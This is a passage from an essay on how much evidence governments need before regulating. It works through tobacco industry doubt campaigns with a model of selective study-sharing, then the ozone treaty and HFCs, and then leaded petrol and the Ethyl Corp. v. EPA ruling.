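Strong rules on tobacco came slowly. In 1965 Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packs, but for several years it stopped states and federal agencies from requiring warnings in advertisements. Cigarette advertising on American television and radio ended in 1971. Bans on smoking in workplaces and restaurants spread mainly from the 1990s, and the Food and Drug Administration gained broad authority over tobacco only in 2009. In Britain, tobacco companies offered voluntary agreements on marketing and labelling. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document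 shows that the companies knew such agreements did not work and promoted them to avoid compulsory rules.

The industry's research bodies lasted until 1998, when the companies settled lawsuits by American states. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that the settlement dissolved three of them, including the successor to the 1954 committee, and that in 2006 a court barred the companies from reviving them.

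Tobacco control appears to have saved many lives. The American Cancer Society (2025) estimates that it averted more than 3.8 million lung cancer deaths in the US between 1970 and 2022. The researchers subtracted actual deaths from expected deaths, according to HealthDay's *More Than 3.8 Million U.S. Lung Cancer Deaths Averted* (2025). *50th Anniversary of the First Surgeon General's Report on Smoking and Health* (2014) gives a total of nearly 8 million deaths averted since 1964, including deaths from other diseases.

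These totals cover more than regulation, because "tobacco control" includes publicity and help with quitting, and some smokers would have stopped on hearing the news. *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model* comes closer to measuring the effect of regulation. It compares the policies adopted after 1993 with a simulation in which none were adopted, and estimates that they prevented about 436,000 deaths by 2017, including more than 56,000 in 2017 alone. The benefits build up as people quit or never start, so delaying such policies by ten years leads to more deaths long after the ten years are over.

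It is harder to say how much of the delay the industry's campaign caused. Doctors and legislators smoked too, and tobacco companies gave politicians a lot of money. Weatherall and colleagues concede that change might have been slow anyway, so they built a model to test whether selected evidence could mislead policymakers without these other causes.

### How true results can mislead

The model contains scientists, policymakers and a propagandist. The scientists have to choose between two actions. Action A is familiar and succeeds half the time. Action B is actually better, but at first nobody knows whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. The simulation then runs in rounds:

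1. Each scientist who thinks B is probably better tries it a fixed number of times. The others stay with A and learn nothing new about B.
2. Scientists share their results with some or all of their colleagues, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
3. Policymakers, who start out sceptical of B, do no research. They hear from a few scientists and update in the same way.
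4. The propagandist looks through all the scientists' results, picks those in which B did worse than A, and sends only those to the policymakers.

Nobody in this version fakes or hides a result, but in many of the simulations the scientists became more than 99 percent sure of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of people who keep smoking stay free of chest disease for ten years. Quitting raises the share to 60 percent, but researchers think quitting might lower it to 40 percent, perhaps because people put on weight. Ten scientists each follow ten people who quit. The numbers who stay free of disease are 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9, for a total of 60 out of 100.

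Each healthy person multiplies the odds that quitting helps by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each sick person divides them by 1.5. So the rule for updating is:

new odds = old odds × 1.5^(healthy − sick)

A policymaker starts at 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3, and knows one scientist, whose study found 6 healthy and 4 sick. A tobacco company then forwards the two studies that had the opposite result, with 3 and 4 healthy.

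| Who | Studies seen | Belief that quitting helps |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist who starts at 55 percent | All ten | Over 99.9 percent |
| The policymaker, without the company | One: 6 of 10 healthy | 43 percent |
| The policymaker, with the company | Three: 6, 4 and 3 of 10 healthy | 6 percent |

After a second round like the first, the policymaker's estimate is about 1 percent. The policymaker's mistake is to treat the company's two studies as a fair sample, even though the company has not lied and the arithmetic is correct.

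Hearing from more scientists helps. In this example, three scientists who each report 6 healthy people out of 10 would cancel the company's influence, and a fourth would outweigh it. Larger studies also help. When quitting really works, a ten-person study has about a one in six chance of finding that fewer than half stayed healthy. For a 100-person study the chance is about one in sixty, so the company would usually have no such result to send. Weatherall and colleagues therefore recommend that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones.

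Adding scientists to the field can make things worse. With twenty scientists instead of ten, the company would have about four misleading studies to forward. The confidence of a policymaker who still knew only one scientist would fall below 1 percent in a single round. A long debate can do similar damage, because each round gives the company more studies to forward.

The model also covers companies that run their own studies and publish only the convenient ones. Their best strategy is to make each study as small as possible. At the extreme, a company could study 1,000 people who quit smoking, treat each person as a separate experiment, and publish only the 400 or so who fell ill. If honest journalists always report one study from each side, policymakers in the model still reach the truth, but often much later. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to give balanced coverage to controversial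 subjects, and Oreskes and Conway found that the tobacco industry used this rule to demand airtime.

The model makes policymakers unusually gullible, since they never ask why a cigarette company is sending them studies. It also lets them count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the company. When the modellers removed this double counting, the propagandist became less effective but the pattern remained. The model shows that the strategy could have worked without fraud, bribery or stupidity, and company documents show that the industry tried it, but the modellers acknowledge that a model cannot establish that this is what happened with tobacco.

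### Who gains from disagreement

Premise 1 requires experts to agree, but legislators can only see whether experts appear to agree. An industry facing a costly rule therefore has reason to keep them looking divided. For tobacco companies, pamphlets and research grants cost little compared with a year of cigarette sales. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", eight years after the study group had declared the case proved. Makers of leaded petrol also paid for much of the early research on its safety.

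Companies have less incentive to spread doubt if the government treats agreement as helpful instead of necessary. In the sealant example, the adviser who took that view would lower the estimated probability of harm a little after a new doubtful study, and the primer would usually still be worth requiring. A company could still gain by spreading doubt, but it would have to change the estimate a great deal to stop a cheap rule.

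Defenders of the condition can reply that people also exaggerate agreement. Campaigners who want to ban a harmless product can forward only the alarming studies, and selective sharing works just as well for them. Officials can exaggerate agreement too. In March 1976 President Ford asked a group of eminent scientists whether anyone objected to vaccinating the whole country against swine flu, and nobody did. More than 40 million Americans had the injection. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine appears to have caused several hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disorder.

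The reply is a good reason to check how experts reached their agreement, but false alarms of this kind may be less common than people suppose. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reports a review of 88 supposed false alarms that confirmed only four. The agency favours precaution, so someone else might have classified a few cases differently, but it would take many such changes to alter the overall result.

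Dissenters are also sometimes right. In 1990 the microbiologist Richard Lacey said publicly that people might catch BSE from beef and called for the slaughter of infected herds. A committee of MPs dismissed him as out of touch. He was right that the disease could spread to people, a danger that a government listening only to the majority would have missed. But he feared the loss of much of a generation, and the actual toll was far smaller.

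Asking who pays a dissenter helps but is not enough, since Hueper was right about asbestos whatever the tobacco industry's motives for backing him. It is more useful to ask what evidence would change the dissenter's mind, and to see whether it does when it arrives. The tobacco industry's research committee said in 1954 that smoking's effects on health needed more study, and its successor was still operating 44 years later.

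## The ozone treaty and when the science was settled

In 1987, before anyone had shown what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to cut the production of chemicals that destroy ozone. Every country has since joined. The United States had banned most spray cans containing these chemicals nine years before the treaty. The ozone layer is therefore a weak example for people who want governments to wait for scientific agreement, though they often cite it as a case where governments waited and then acted well.

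Ozone is a form of oxygen. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

### A theory that scientists could test in parts

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases. Manufacturers had put them in refrigerators since the 1930s and in spray cans since the Second World War, because they neither burn nor poison anyone. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs were a threat to the ozone layer:

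1. CFCs are so stable that they survive long enough for winds to carry them into the stratosphere, which can take ten years.
2. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine.
3. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so one chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.
4. More ultraviolet light reaches the ground. Each 1 percent loss of ozone would cause about 2 percent more skin cancer.

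In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) describe how quickly other researchers tested the early steps. Weather balloon measurements showed that CFCs were in the stratosphere in the predicted amounts and thinned out above about 15 kilometres, as expected if light was destroying them. Laboratory experiments showed that ultraviolet light split chlorine from the molecules. Within about a year, even the industry conceded these early steps.

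By 1976, most specialists accepted that CFCs would destroy some ozone, but they had not measured any loss and were unsure how large it would become. Ozone levels fluctuate by as much as 25 percent from day to day, so most scientists thought they could not detect a human effect until about 5 percent of the ozone was gone.

American sales of CFCs were worth $400–450 million a year, and the industry wanted proof before the government acted. The American Chemical Society complained that a restriction would be the first regulation "based entirely on an unverified scientific prediction". The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended waiting for further study. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most CFC sprays in 1978 anyway, but left refrigerators and air conditioners alone because they were harder to do without.

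The US ban on CFC sprays was an inexpensive precaution, since manufacturers had already begun to switch to other sprays. It also mattered globally, because the US accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s. Morone and Woodhouse see the ban as a way to gain time for research. Sweden and Canada had also banned CFC sprays by 1980, and Denmark and Norway soon followed, but most of Europe did not.

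### Estimates that kept moving

Over the next few years the forecasts rose, fell and rose again.

| Year of estimate | Eventual loss of ozone | What the US government did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7 percent | Banned most CFC sprays |
| 1979 | 16.5 percent | Proposed a limit on total CFC production |
| 1982 | 6–12 percent | Promised a rule and never proposed it |
| 1983 | 2–4 percent | Added no controls |
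| 1984–85 | About 15 percent, if use kept growing | Pressed for an international agreement |

The forecasts changed partly because the chemistry improved. By the early 1980s the models covered about 200 reactions, more than twice as many as in 1974, and researchers had found that aircraft exhaust at lower altitudes creates some ozone. But every forecast also depended on how much CFC the world would use, and chemists have no special knowledge of that. The 1979 panel expected a 16.5 percent loss of ozone if production stayed constant, and a loss of at least 30 percent if production grew by 7 percent a year until 2000. Morone and Woodhouse complain that the National Research Council's panels usually chose one plausible growth rate instead of showing politicians several.

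Regulation did not depend only on the scientific estimates. The EPA proposed limiting CFC production when the forecast of ozone loss was at its highest, but dropped the proposal after receiving about 2,000 formal complaints, many of them organised by an alliance of some 500 companies.

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to share research but did not limit CFCs. They agreed to meet again in 1987 to discuss a limit, and the Soviet Union promised for the first time to disclose its CFC use.

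### A hole that nobody had predicted

Two months later, in May 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. None of the models had predicted this. Satellite data confirmed that the loss covered the whole continent.

Experts disagreed about the cause of the ozone loss over Antarctica. Some atmospheric chemists thought chlorine from CFCs was reacting on the surface of icy clouds, which form only in extreme cold. Other scientists thought that winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, or that a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone. An expedition in 1986 found unusual amounts of reactive chlorine there, but this did not convince supporters of the wind theory.

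The negotiators left the hole out of their formal discussions because it was unexplained. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later insisted that they had based the treaty on forecasts of gradual global ozone loss. The political scientist Karen Litfin doubts that they could ignore a hole the size of a continent, and thinks it made the gloomier forecasts more persuasive. Litfin is probably right that the hole affected the mood of the talks, but scientists had not yet agreed on its cause.

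Delegates signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required rich countries to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by 1999. It also froze their use of three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten more years to comply.

That same day, a converted spy plane flying from southern Chile collected some of the evidence that settled what caused the ozone hole. As the plane entered the hole, its instruments recorded a steep rise in chlorine monoxide, a compound that forms when chlorine attacks ozone. Peaks in chlorine monoxide matched dips in ozone, a pattern that winds or the sun could not easily explain. Scientists announced preliminary results two weeks after the signing.

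The evidence of worldwide loss came later still. The US Senate unanimously approved the treaty on 14 March 1988. The next day, an international panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone over the populated northern latitudes had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent since 1969, after allowing for natural cycles, and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole.

The treaty came before the decisive evidence, but experts already agreed on some points. In September 1987 most accepted that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer if their use kept growing. They still disagreed about the ozone hole and about how much ozone would be lost, and they had not confirmed any global loss.

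The new evidence had its largest effect on later decisions. On 4 March 1988 the head of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told three senators that the science did not show a need for dramatic cuts. On 24 March, nine days after the panel reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Britain, long one of the most reluctant governments, hosted a conference in 1989 to win support for stronger controls. In London in June 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end production of the main CFCs in rich countries by 2000, and two years later brought the date forward to 1996.

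### Why governments acted

Scholars have offered several explanations for the treaty's success. A good way to test each one is to look for times or places where the supposed cause was present but little happened.

Haas argues that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials persuaded governments from inside. Members held posts at the EPA, NASA and the United Nations Environment Programme, and the US acted early. They had less influence in Britain and France, where ministers listened more to chemical companies. This explanation fits the differences between countries well, but it does not explain the timing, because the American network already existed in the early 1980s, when the EPA abandoned its rule.

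Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives more credit to formal assessments than to individual scientists. Before 1986 each government could cite its own national reports. Then about 150 scientists from several countries produced a joint assessment, and in April 1987 modellers met in Würzburg, Germany, to compare their forecasts for the same sets of controls. Their models largely agreed about which controls would prevent serious ozone loss. After that it was harder for a delegation to defend its position by choosing a convenient model. But the assessment could not determine how large a cut the negotiators should agree to. The 50 percent cut was a compromise between the Americans, who had sought cuts of up to 95 percent, and the European Community, which had wanted little more than a cap.

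Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the US supported the treaty because it expected to gain far more than it would pay. The economist Scott Barrett had already tabulated the EPA's estimates, in 1985 dollars:

| | US benefits | US costs | Global ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | 50 percent |
| The US cuts alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion | 49 percent |
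| Countries carry out the treaty | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | About 1 percent |

Given these figures, disagreement about the science mattered less than it might have. Even an official who thought the theory had only a 2 percent chance of being right would have calculated that unilateral US cuts had an expected benefit of about $27 billion (0.02 × $1,363 billion), for a cost of $21 billion. The benefits were mainly to Americans' health, many of them far in the future, and the EPA discounted future lives only lightly. A higher discount rate would shrink the benefits, but they were about 65 times the costs.

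Not everyone accepts Sunstein's explanation. Daniel Magraw, replying to Sunstein, criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects that national totals are a poor guide to what politicians do. This is a fair point, since chemical companies lobby politicians, unlike the people who will avoid skin cancer in 2060. Still, perceived national interest helps explain why two governments with the same science behaved so differently. The US supported ozone controls early but generally opposed binding controls on greenhouse gases, while Britain did the reverse (Orszag and Dinan, 2011).

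Even if the estimates explain American policy, they cannot explain the treaty's success. The United States would have gained by acting alone, because that would have delayed the damage by decades, but by 2100 almost as much ozone would have been lost as with no controls. The estimates are also not a real alternative to the scientific explanations, because the EPA needed the scientists' forecast of ozone loss to calculate the benefits.

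The structure of the industry made an agreement easier. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, DuPont alone about a quarter, and they had the laboratories to develop alternatives. A common rule would also give them a market for more expensive replacements. But the industry had been just as concentrated in 1980, when it fought the EPA's proposal. DuPont scaled back its search for substitutes soon afterwards because it no longer expected a rule, and resumed the search in 1986, when one looked likely again.

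Barrett puts more weight than Sunstein on enforcement and on "leakage", which happens when production moves to countries outside an agreement. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by banning trade in CFCs with non-members, and later trade in some products that contained them. A country that stayed out risked losing its supply and its export markets. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars with air conditioning, had an obvious reason to join. Despite this threat, China and India stayed out until the 1990 meeting created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the switch, with $160 million for the first three years and $80 million more if those two joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

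None of these causes would have been enough alone. Scientific agreement had not swayed most of Europe for a decade, and the American gains could not stop other countries from producing the chemicals. Trade restrictions hurt countries outside a treaty only once the large economies have joined. Most plausibly, the US joined because action was cheap and the forecast was credible, a shared assessment narrowed the dispute with Europe, and trade rules and money brought in almost every other country.

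### What the treaty achieved

The world made about a million tonnes of CFCs a year in the late 1980s and now makes very little for the uses the treaty controls. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, puts the total phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5 percent.

The ozone layer responds slowly because CFCs can last for a century. Since about 2000, the amount of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third relative to the level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In its 2022 assessment, the UN expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due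 at the end of the year.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of progress. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the Antarctic air cold. NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, reports that it averaged 9.6 million square miles during its peak season. If the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000, the same weather would have made the hole one to two million square miles larger.

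That comparison understates the treaty's effect, because without controls the chemicals would have kept rising after 2000. In 2009 a team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman simulated a world in which CFC use kept growing by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, 17 percent of the ozone was gone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065. This is closer to a worst case than a forecast, since some companies would surely have cut back without a treaty, as American spray makers did in the 1970s. But voluntary cuts would have had to be enormous to produce anything like the actual fall in these chemicals.

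The treaty has gaps. According to research reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), space debris and leaks of chemicals used as raw materials could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to ten years. The treaty exempts these raw materials because negotiators assumed factories would use them up.

### Replacements that warmed the climate

Companies first replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none because they contain no chlorine. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016, global use of them was growing 10 to 15 percent a year as countries phased out the older gases and people bought more air conditioners.

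The warming from HFCs was a harmful side effect, but switching from CFCs still helped the climate. CFCs trap heat too, and a tonne of the one most commonly used in refrigerators warms the planet seven or eight times as much as a tonne of the HFC that typically replaced it. However, HFC use would keep growing as long as demand for cooling did.

Scientists knew in the 1990s that HFCs trap heat, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change listed them. But governments did not agree to add HFCs to the ozone treaty until the Kigali Amendment of October 2016. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) notes that HFCs were the first chemicals in the treaty that do not themselves deplete ozone. Members must cut production and use by 80 to 85 percent. The final deadlines start in 2036 for rich countries and run to 2047 for the last developing countries.

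By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Secretariat expected annual HFC emissions to almost triple between 2020 and 2050 without the amendment. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will prevent 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Most of that benefit depends on cuts that countries have yet to make.

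### A treaty that members could tighten

The ozone case counts against the claim that agreement on the risk is necessary. Premise 1 requires experts to agree on roughly how large the harm is, but in the decade before the treaty their central estimates of ozone loss ranged from about 3 percent to more than 16 percent. A defender could weaken the premise to require only agreement that the danger is real. The ozone treaty would meet that condition, but so would the American spray ban, because by 1976 most specialists had accepted that the danger was real. Under the weaker premise, governments should therefore act much earlier than people who cite ozone as a reason to wait usually have in mind.

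Everyone accepted that using fewer CFCs would reduce ozone loss, but they disputed how deep the cuts should go and whether industry could afford them. In 1987 no substitute was ready for many uses, and DuPont's stop-start research on substitutes suggests that the prospect of regulation helped to produce agreement on the remedy. HFCs were later agreed on as a substitute because they do not deplete ozone, but they now have to be replaced because they warm the climate.

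Conditions for enforcing the ozone treaty were very good, so the case cannot show whether regulation works without enforcement. A handful of companies made the gases in large plants, and each government could work out its country's use by adding imports to production and subtracting exports. Scientists could also check countries' reports against measurements of the air, which is how they caught illegal production of one CFC in 2018. They have since found more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere than the reports can explain. In November 2026 the treaty's members asked for more research on this gap but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

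Governments could act on incomplete knowledge because they could correct the treaty later. As signed in 1987, it would have failed. The EPA estimated that emissions had to fall by about 85 percent just to stop CFCs from building up, and the treaty required a cut of 50 percent. But it also required a review of the science, technology and costs at least every four years. If new evidence showed greater danger, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' use of the chemicals could deepen the cuts, and the change would bind every member without a new round of ratification. Adding a new chemical still took an amendment that each country had to ratify. A government unsure of the science in 1987 was therefore agreeing to an affordable first cut and a scheduled review. By the first review, in 1990, scientists had explained the ozone hole.

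## How much evidence to require before acting

A standard of proof is a rule about how strong the evidence of danger must be before a regulator may or must act. Requiring most experts to agree on a risk before a government acts is one such standard. The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol set a fairly low standard, partly because they could correct the treaty later. American officials set a high one for leaded petrol. They waited about 50 years for proof of harm, and for most of that time they left the research to the companies selling the product.

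### Standards and burdens of proof

The standard of proof is the amount of evidence needed, and the burden of proof is the duty to supply it. In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil suits the person suing only has to show that the claim is more likely true than false. The standard for regulators varies because legislatures set it separately in each law.

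| American law | What someone has to show | Who has to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollutants in general (1970) | The pollutant has an "adverse effect" on health or welfare | The regulator |
| Fuel additives (1970) | The emissions "will endanger" health or welfare | The regulator |
| Fuel additives (1977) | The emissions "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare | The regulator |
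| New medicines (since 1962) | The drug is safe and works | The manufacturer |

The European Union has moved part of the burden of providing evidence about industrial chemicals onto companies. Percival writes in *Risk, Uncertainty and Precaution* that anyone who makes or sells more than a tonne of a chemical there each year must register it and supply data on its properties.

Scientists usually call a result statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as striking less than 5 percent of the time. This helps keep false findings out of journals, and scientists who aren't yet convinced can run another study. But a regulator who waits for more evidence about a substance is in effect deciding to let people go on breathing or eating it in the meantime.

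If four workers at a factory develop a rare lung disease over ten years, when two would be expected, the excess is not statistically significant, because chance alone would produce four or more cases about 14 percent of the time. If the likely cause is a solvent and the remedy is a few extractor fans, a regulator could reasonably order the fans anyway. If the only remedy is to close the factory, it could reasonably ask for a larger study first. The usual 5 percent threshold for significance is the same in both situations because it doesn't take into account the size of the harm or the cost of the remedy. Arguments over "evidence-based" AI policy are partly about the same choice of how much evidence to require before acting.

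### Leaded petrol goes on sale

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, a researcher at General Motors who later invented CFCs, found that tetraethyl lead stopped engine "knock", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Eliminating it let carmakers build more powerful engines.

Doctors already knew that lead was a poison. In December 1922 the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, wrote to the chairman of DuPont to ask whether small daily doses from car exhaust might build up in people's bodies. Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect (Percival, 2006, *Who's Afraid of the Precautionary Principle?*), but he had no experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale two months later.

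General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. In *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz found letters showing how much control the companies had over this research. The bureau agreed to stay silent while the work went on and avoided the word "lead" even in its internal correspondence. It later gave the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors had helped set up to sell the additive, the right to approve anything the bureau published.

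In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers who processed tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that its animal tests had found no danger to the public. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded petrol anyway.

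### The hearing of 1925

In May 1925 the Surgeon General brought companies, unions and health scientists together in Washington. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save oil, and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, wanted companies to prove such a substance harmless before anyone could sell it for general use. He predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton, one of the country's leading authorities on lead, said it was possible to control conditions in a factory but asked how anyone could control the whole country.

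Most of the public health professionals disagreed with Henderson and Hamilton. The president of the American Public Health Association said that statistics from large cities gave no grounds for a ban. Emery Hayhurst of Ohio's health department argued that 27 months of sales should have been enough to reveal any poisonings. That was weak evidence of safety, because lead accumulates and its effects can take years to appear. Few people knew that Hayhurst was a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. In private, he agreed with a colleague who had written that lead "has no business in the human body", but he feared that human progress could not go on under such restrictions.

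The meeting lasted less than seven hours and included little discussion of alternatives to tetraethyl lead. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes one that Midgley had promoted himself. In 1921 he drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol blended with 30 percent alcohol, and praised the blend for burning cleanly without knock. By 1925, he and his employer were saying that only tetraethyl lead would do. Alcohol was expensive, and Midgley estimated two dollars a gallon for alcohol made from farm waste. But in military tests in 1933, a blend with 20 percent alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol.

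The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. In seven months the committee examined 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers, and concluded that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that wider and longer use might cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General. Allowing the product while scientists kept watch was a sensible compromise on paper, but the government never did the follow-up research.

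### Forty years of industry research

For the next four decades the companies paid for nearly all research on leaded petrol. Most of it came from Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose Cincinnati laboratory started with a $130,000 gift from Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors. Kehoe found lead in workers who handled the additive and in others at the same plant, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and therefore not very harmful. Critics objected that everyone in the plant had been exposed. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City, found lead in them too, and took this as confirmation of his view. But the farmers could have taken in lead from other human sources, and Kehoe had found it in their food and utensils.

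In 1958 the industry asked to raise the amount of lead in petrol by a third. A Public Health Service committee agreed without trying to find out how much lead cars had already put into the air.

The first serious challenge came from outside medicine. Clair Patterson, a geochemist, had worked out the age of the Earth from traces of lead in meteorites. He had to keep stray lead out of his samples, and in doing so he discovered how much of it there was. In 1965 he estimated that the average American carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead, so Kehoe had mistaken typical levels for natural ones. Percival cites similar evidence from Greenland's ice, where lead had reached 20 times its ancient level by 1750 and more than 400 times in modern layers.

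Kehoe and Patterson testified to the Senate in 1966. Kehoe said that research had removed the problem "from the realm of urgency". When senators asked whether a non-toxic substitute would be better, he replied that scientists would first have to study it extensively, because new materials have unknown effects. Nobody had required such study of leaded petrol before it went on sale. Patterson testified that lead in the air already threatened public health, and pointed out that people in cities had more lead in their blood than people in the countryside. This difference was good evidence of exposure, but it did not show that ordinary levels made anyone ill.

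Evidence of that kind came in 1979, when the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues published a study of Massachusetts schoolchildren. They compared children with high and low levels of lead in their baby teeth. None had obvious symptoms of lead poisoning, but the high-lead group scored about four IQ points lower after the researchers allowed for differences such as parents' education. Teachers also rated these children as more distractible. Two psychologists with ties to the lead industry later accused Needleman of misconduct, and a university hearing cleared him in 1992. A single study cannot rule out every difference between families, but later research in several countries found the same pattern.

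### *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*

The US government had begun to restrict leaded petrol several years before Needleman's study, at first for reasons other than health. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel. To comply, carmakers fitted catalytic converters. Lead ruins these devices, so in January 1973 the EPA required lead-free petrol for the cars that had them. Later that year it issued a second rule, on health grounds, which limited lead to an average of half a gram per gallon across all petrol by 1979. Makers of lead additives sued to overturn it.

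The law let the EPA restrict an additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The companies said this required proof that petrol lead on its own caused actual harm. A three-judge panel sided with them, two to one. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel wanted facts showing that cars add a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies, and that this amount is a significant hazard to a substantial part of the population.

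The full court reversed that decision in March 1976 by five votes to four. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), Judge J. Skelly Wright gave several reasons:

- **Danger is different from harm.** A hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it.
- **Probability and severity trade off.** A small chance of a great harm can be as dangerous as a large chance of a small one.
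- **Sources add up.** Suppose that people get 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from the air and another 30 from food. Neither amount is dangerous alone, but 60 is. Under the companies' test, nobody could regulate either source.
- **Nobody could have produced the proof yet.** Cars had emitted lead at the current rate for only 15 to 20 years, everyone breathed it, and scientists could not ethically poison people to see what happened.

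Wright allowed the EPA to draw conclusions from incomplete evidence, but he required it to justify them rationally and barred it from acting on "hunches or wild guesses".

Judge Wilkey, dissenting, argued that after 50 years of use the best evidence of danger would be harm that had already happened. This is a good argument about most old products, since years of safe use are some evidence of safety. It is weaker here because the industry had done most of the research into harm, and because a child who loses four IQ points does not go to hospital for it. Wilkey also accused the EPA of picking the studies it liked. A survey of seven cities had found elevated blood lead in only 0.15 percent of adults, though the EPA considered its methods flawed.

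Congress sided with the majority in 1977, when it changed the wording to "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger". In 1980, however, the Supreme Court raised the standard for regulating workplace chemicals. It threw out a limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia, because the workplace safety agency had not first shown that the existing risk was "significant". The agency did not impose the limit until 1987, ten years after its first attempt.

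### What happened to blood lead

Between 1976 and 1980 a national health survey measured lead in the blood of thousands of Americans. The average fell 37 percent, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre), closely following the decline in lead used in petrol. Percival explains why this was strong evidence. Blood lead fell at every age, so old paint, which mainly poisons small children, could not be the explanation. The link held after researchers allowed for income, race and region. Other studies found that blood lead rose and fell with seasonal changes in petrol sales.

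The health rule that the court upheld caused only part of this fall. Much of it came from drivers replacing old cars with new ones whose converters needed lead-free petrol. But the survey results changed government policy. In February 1982 the EPA had proposed to relax or scrap its lead limits to save refiners money, and had barely considered health. After the results became available, it tightened the limits instead.

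In 1984 the agency calculated that removing 90 percent of the lead still in petrol would raise the cost of making it by less than 1 percent. It estimated that the benefits would exceed the costs by several billion dollars, and that by 1986 about 50,000 fewer children would have more than 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The cut took effect in 1986, and Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from the end of 1995. By 1988–91 average blood lead in the US had fallen to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre, though manufacturers had also stopped sealing most food cans with lead. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

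The regulators were too lenient. The court had described 40 micrograms per decilitre as a conservative threshold for danger, but researchers have since linked lead to brain damage in children at 5 micrograms and below. The average American in 1976 had almost three times that much. Needleman and Gee report that there seems to be no safe level.

The survey also shows a weakness in the advice to wait for proof. Scientists could identify petrol as the source so clearly because its lead content was falling. If the government had waited for conclusive evidence before changing anything, this evidence would not have existed.

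### When acting now beats waiting

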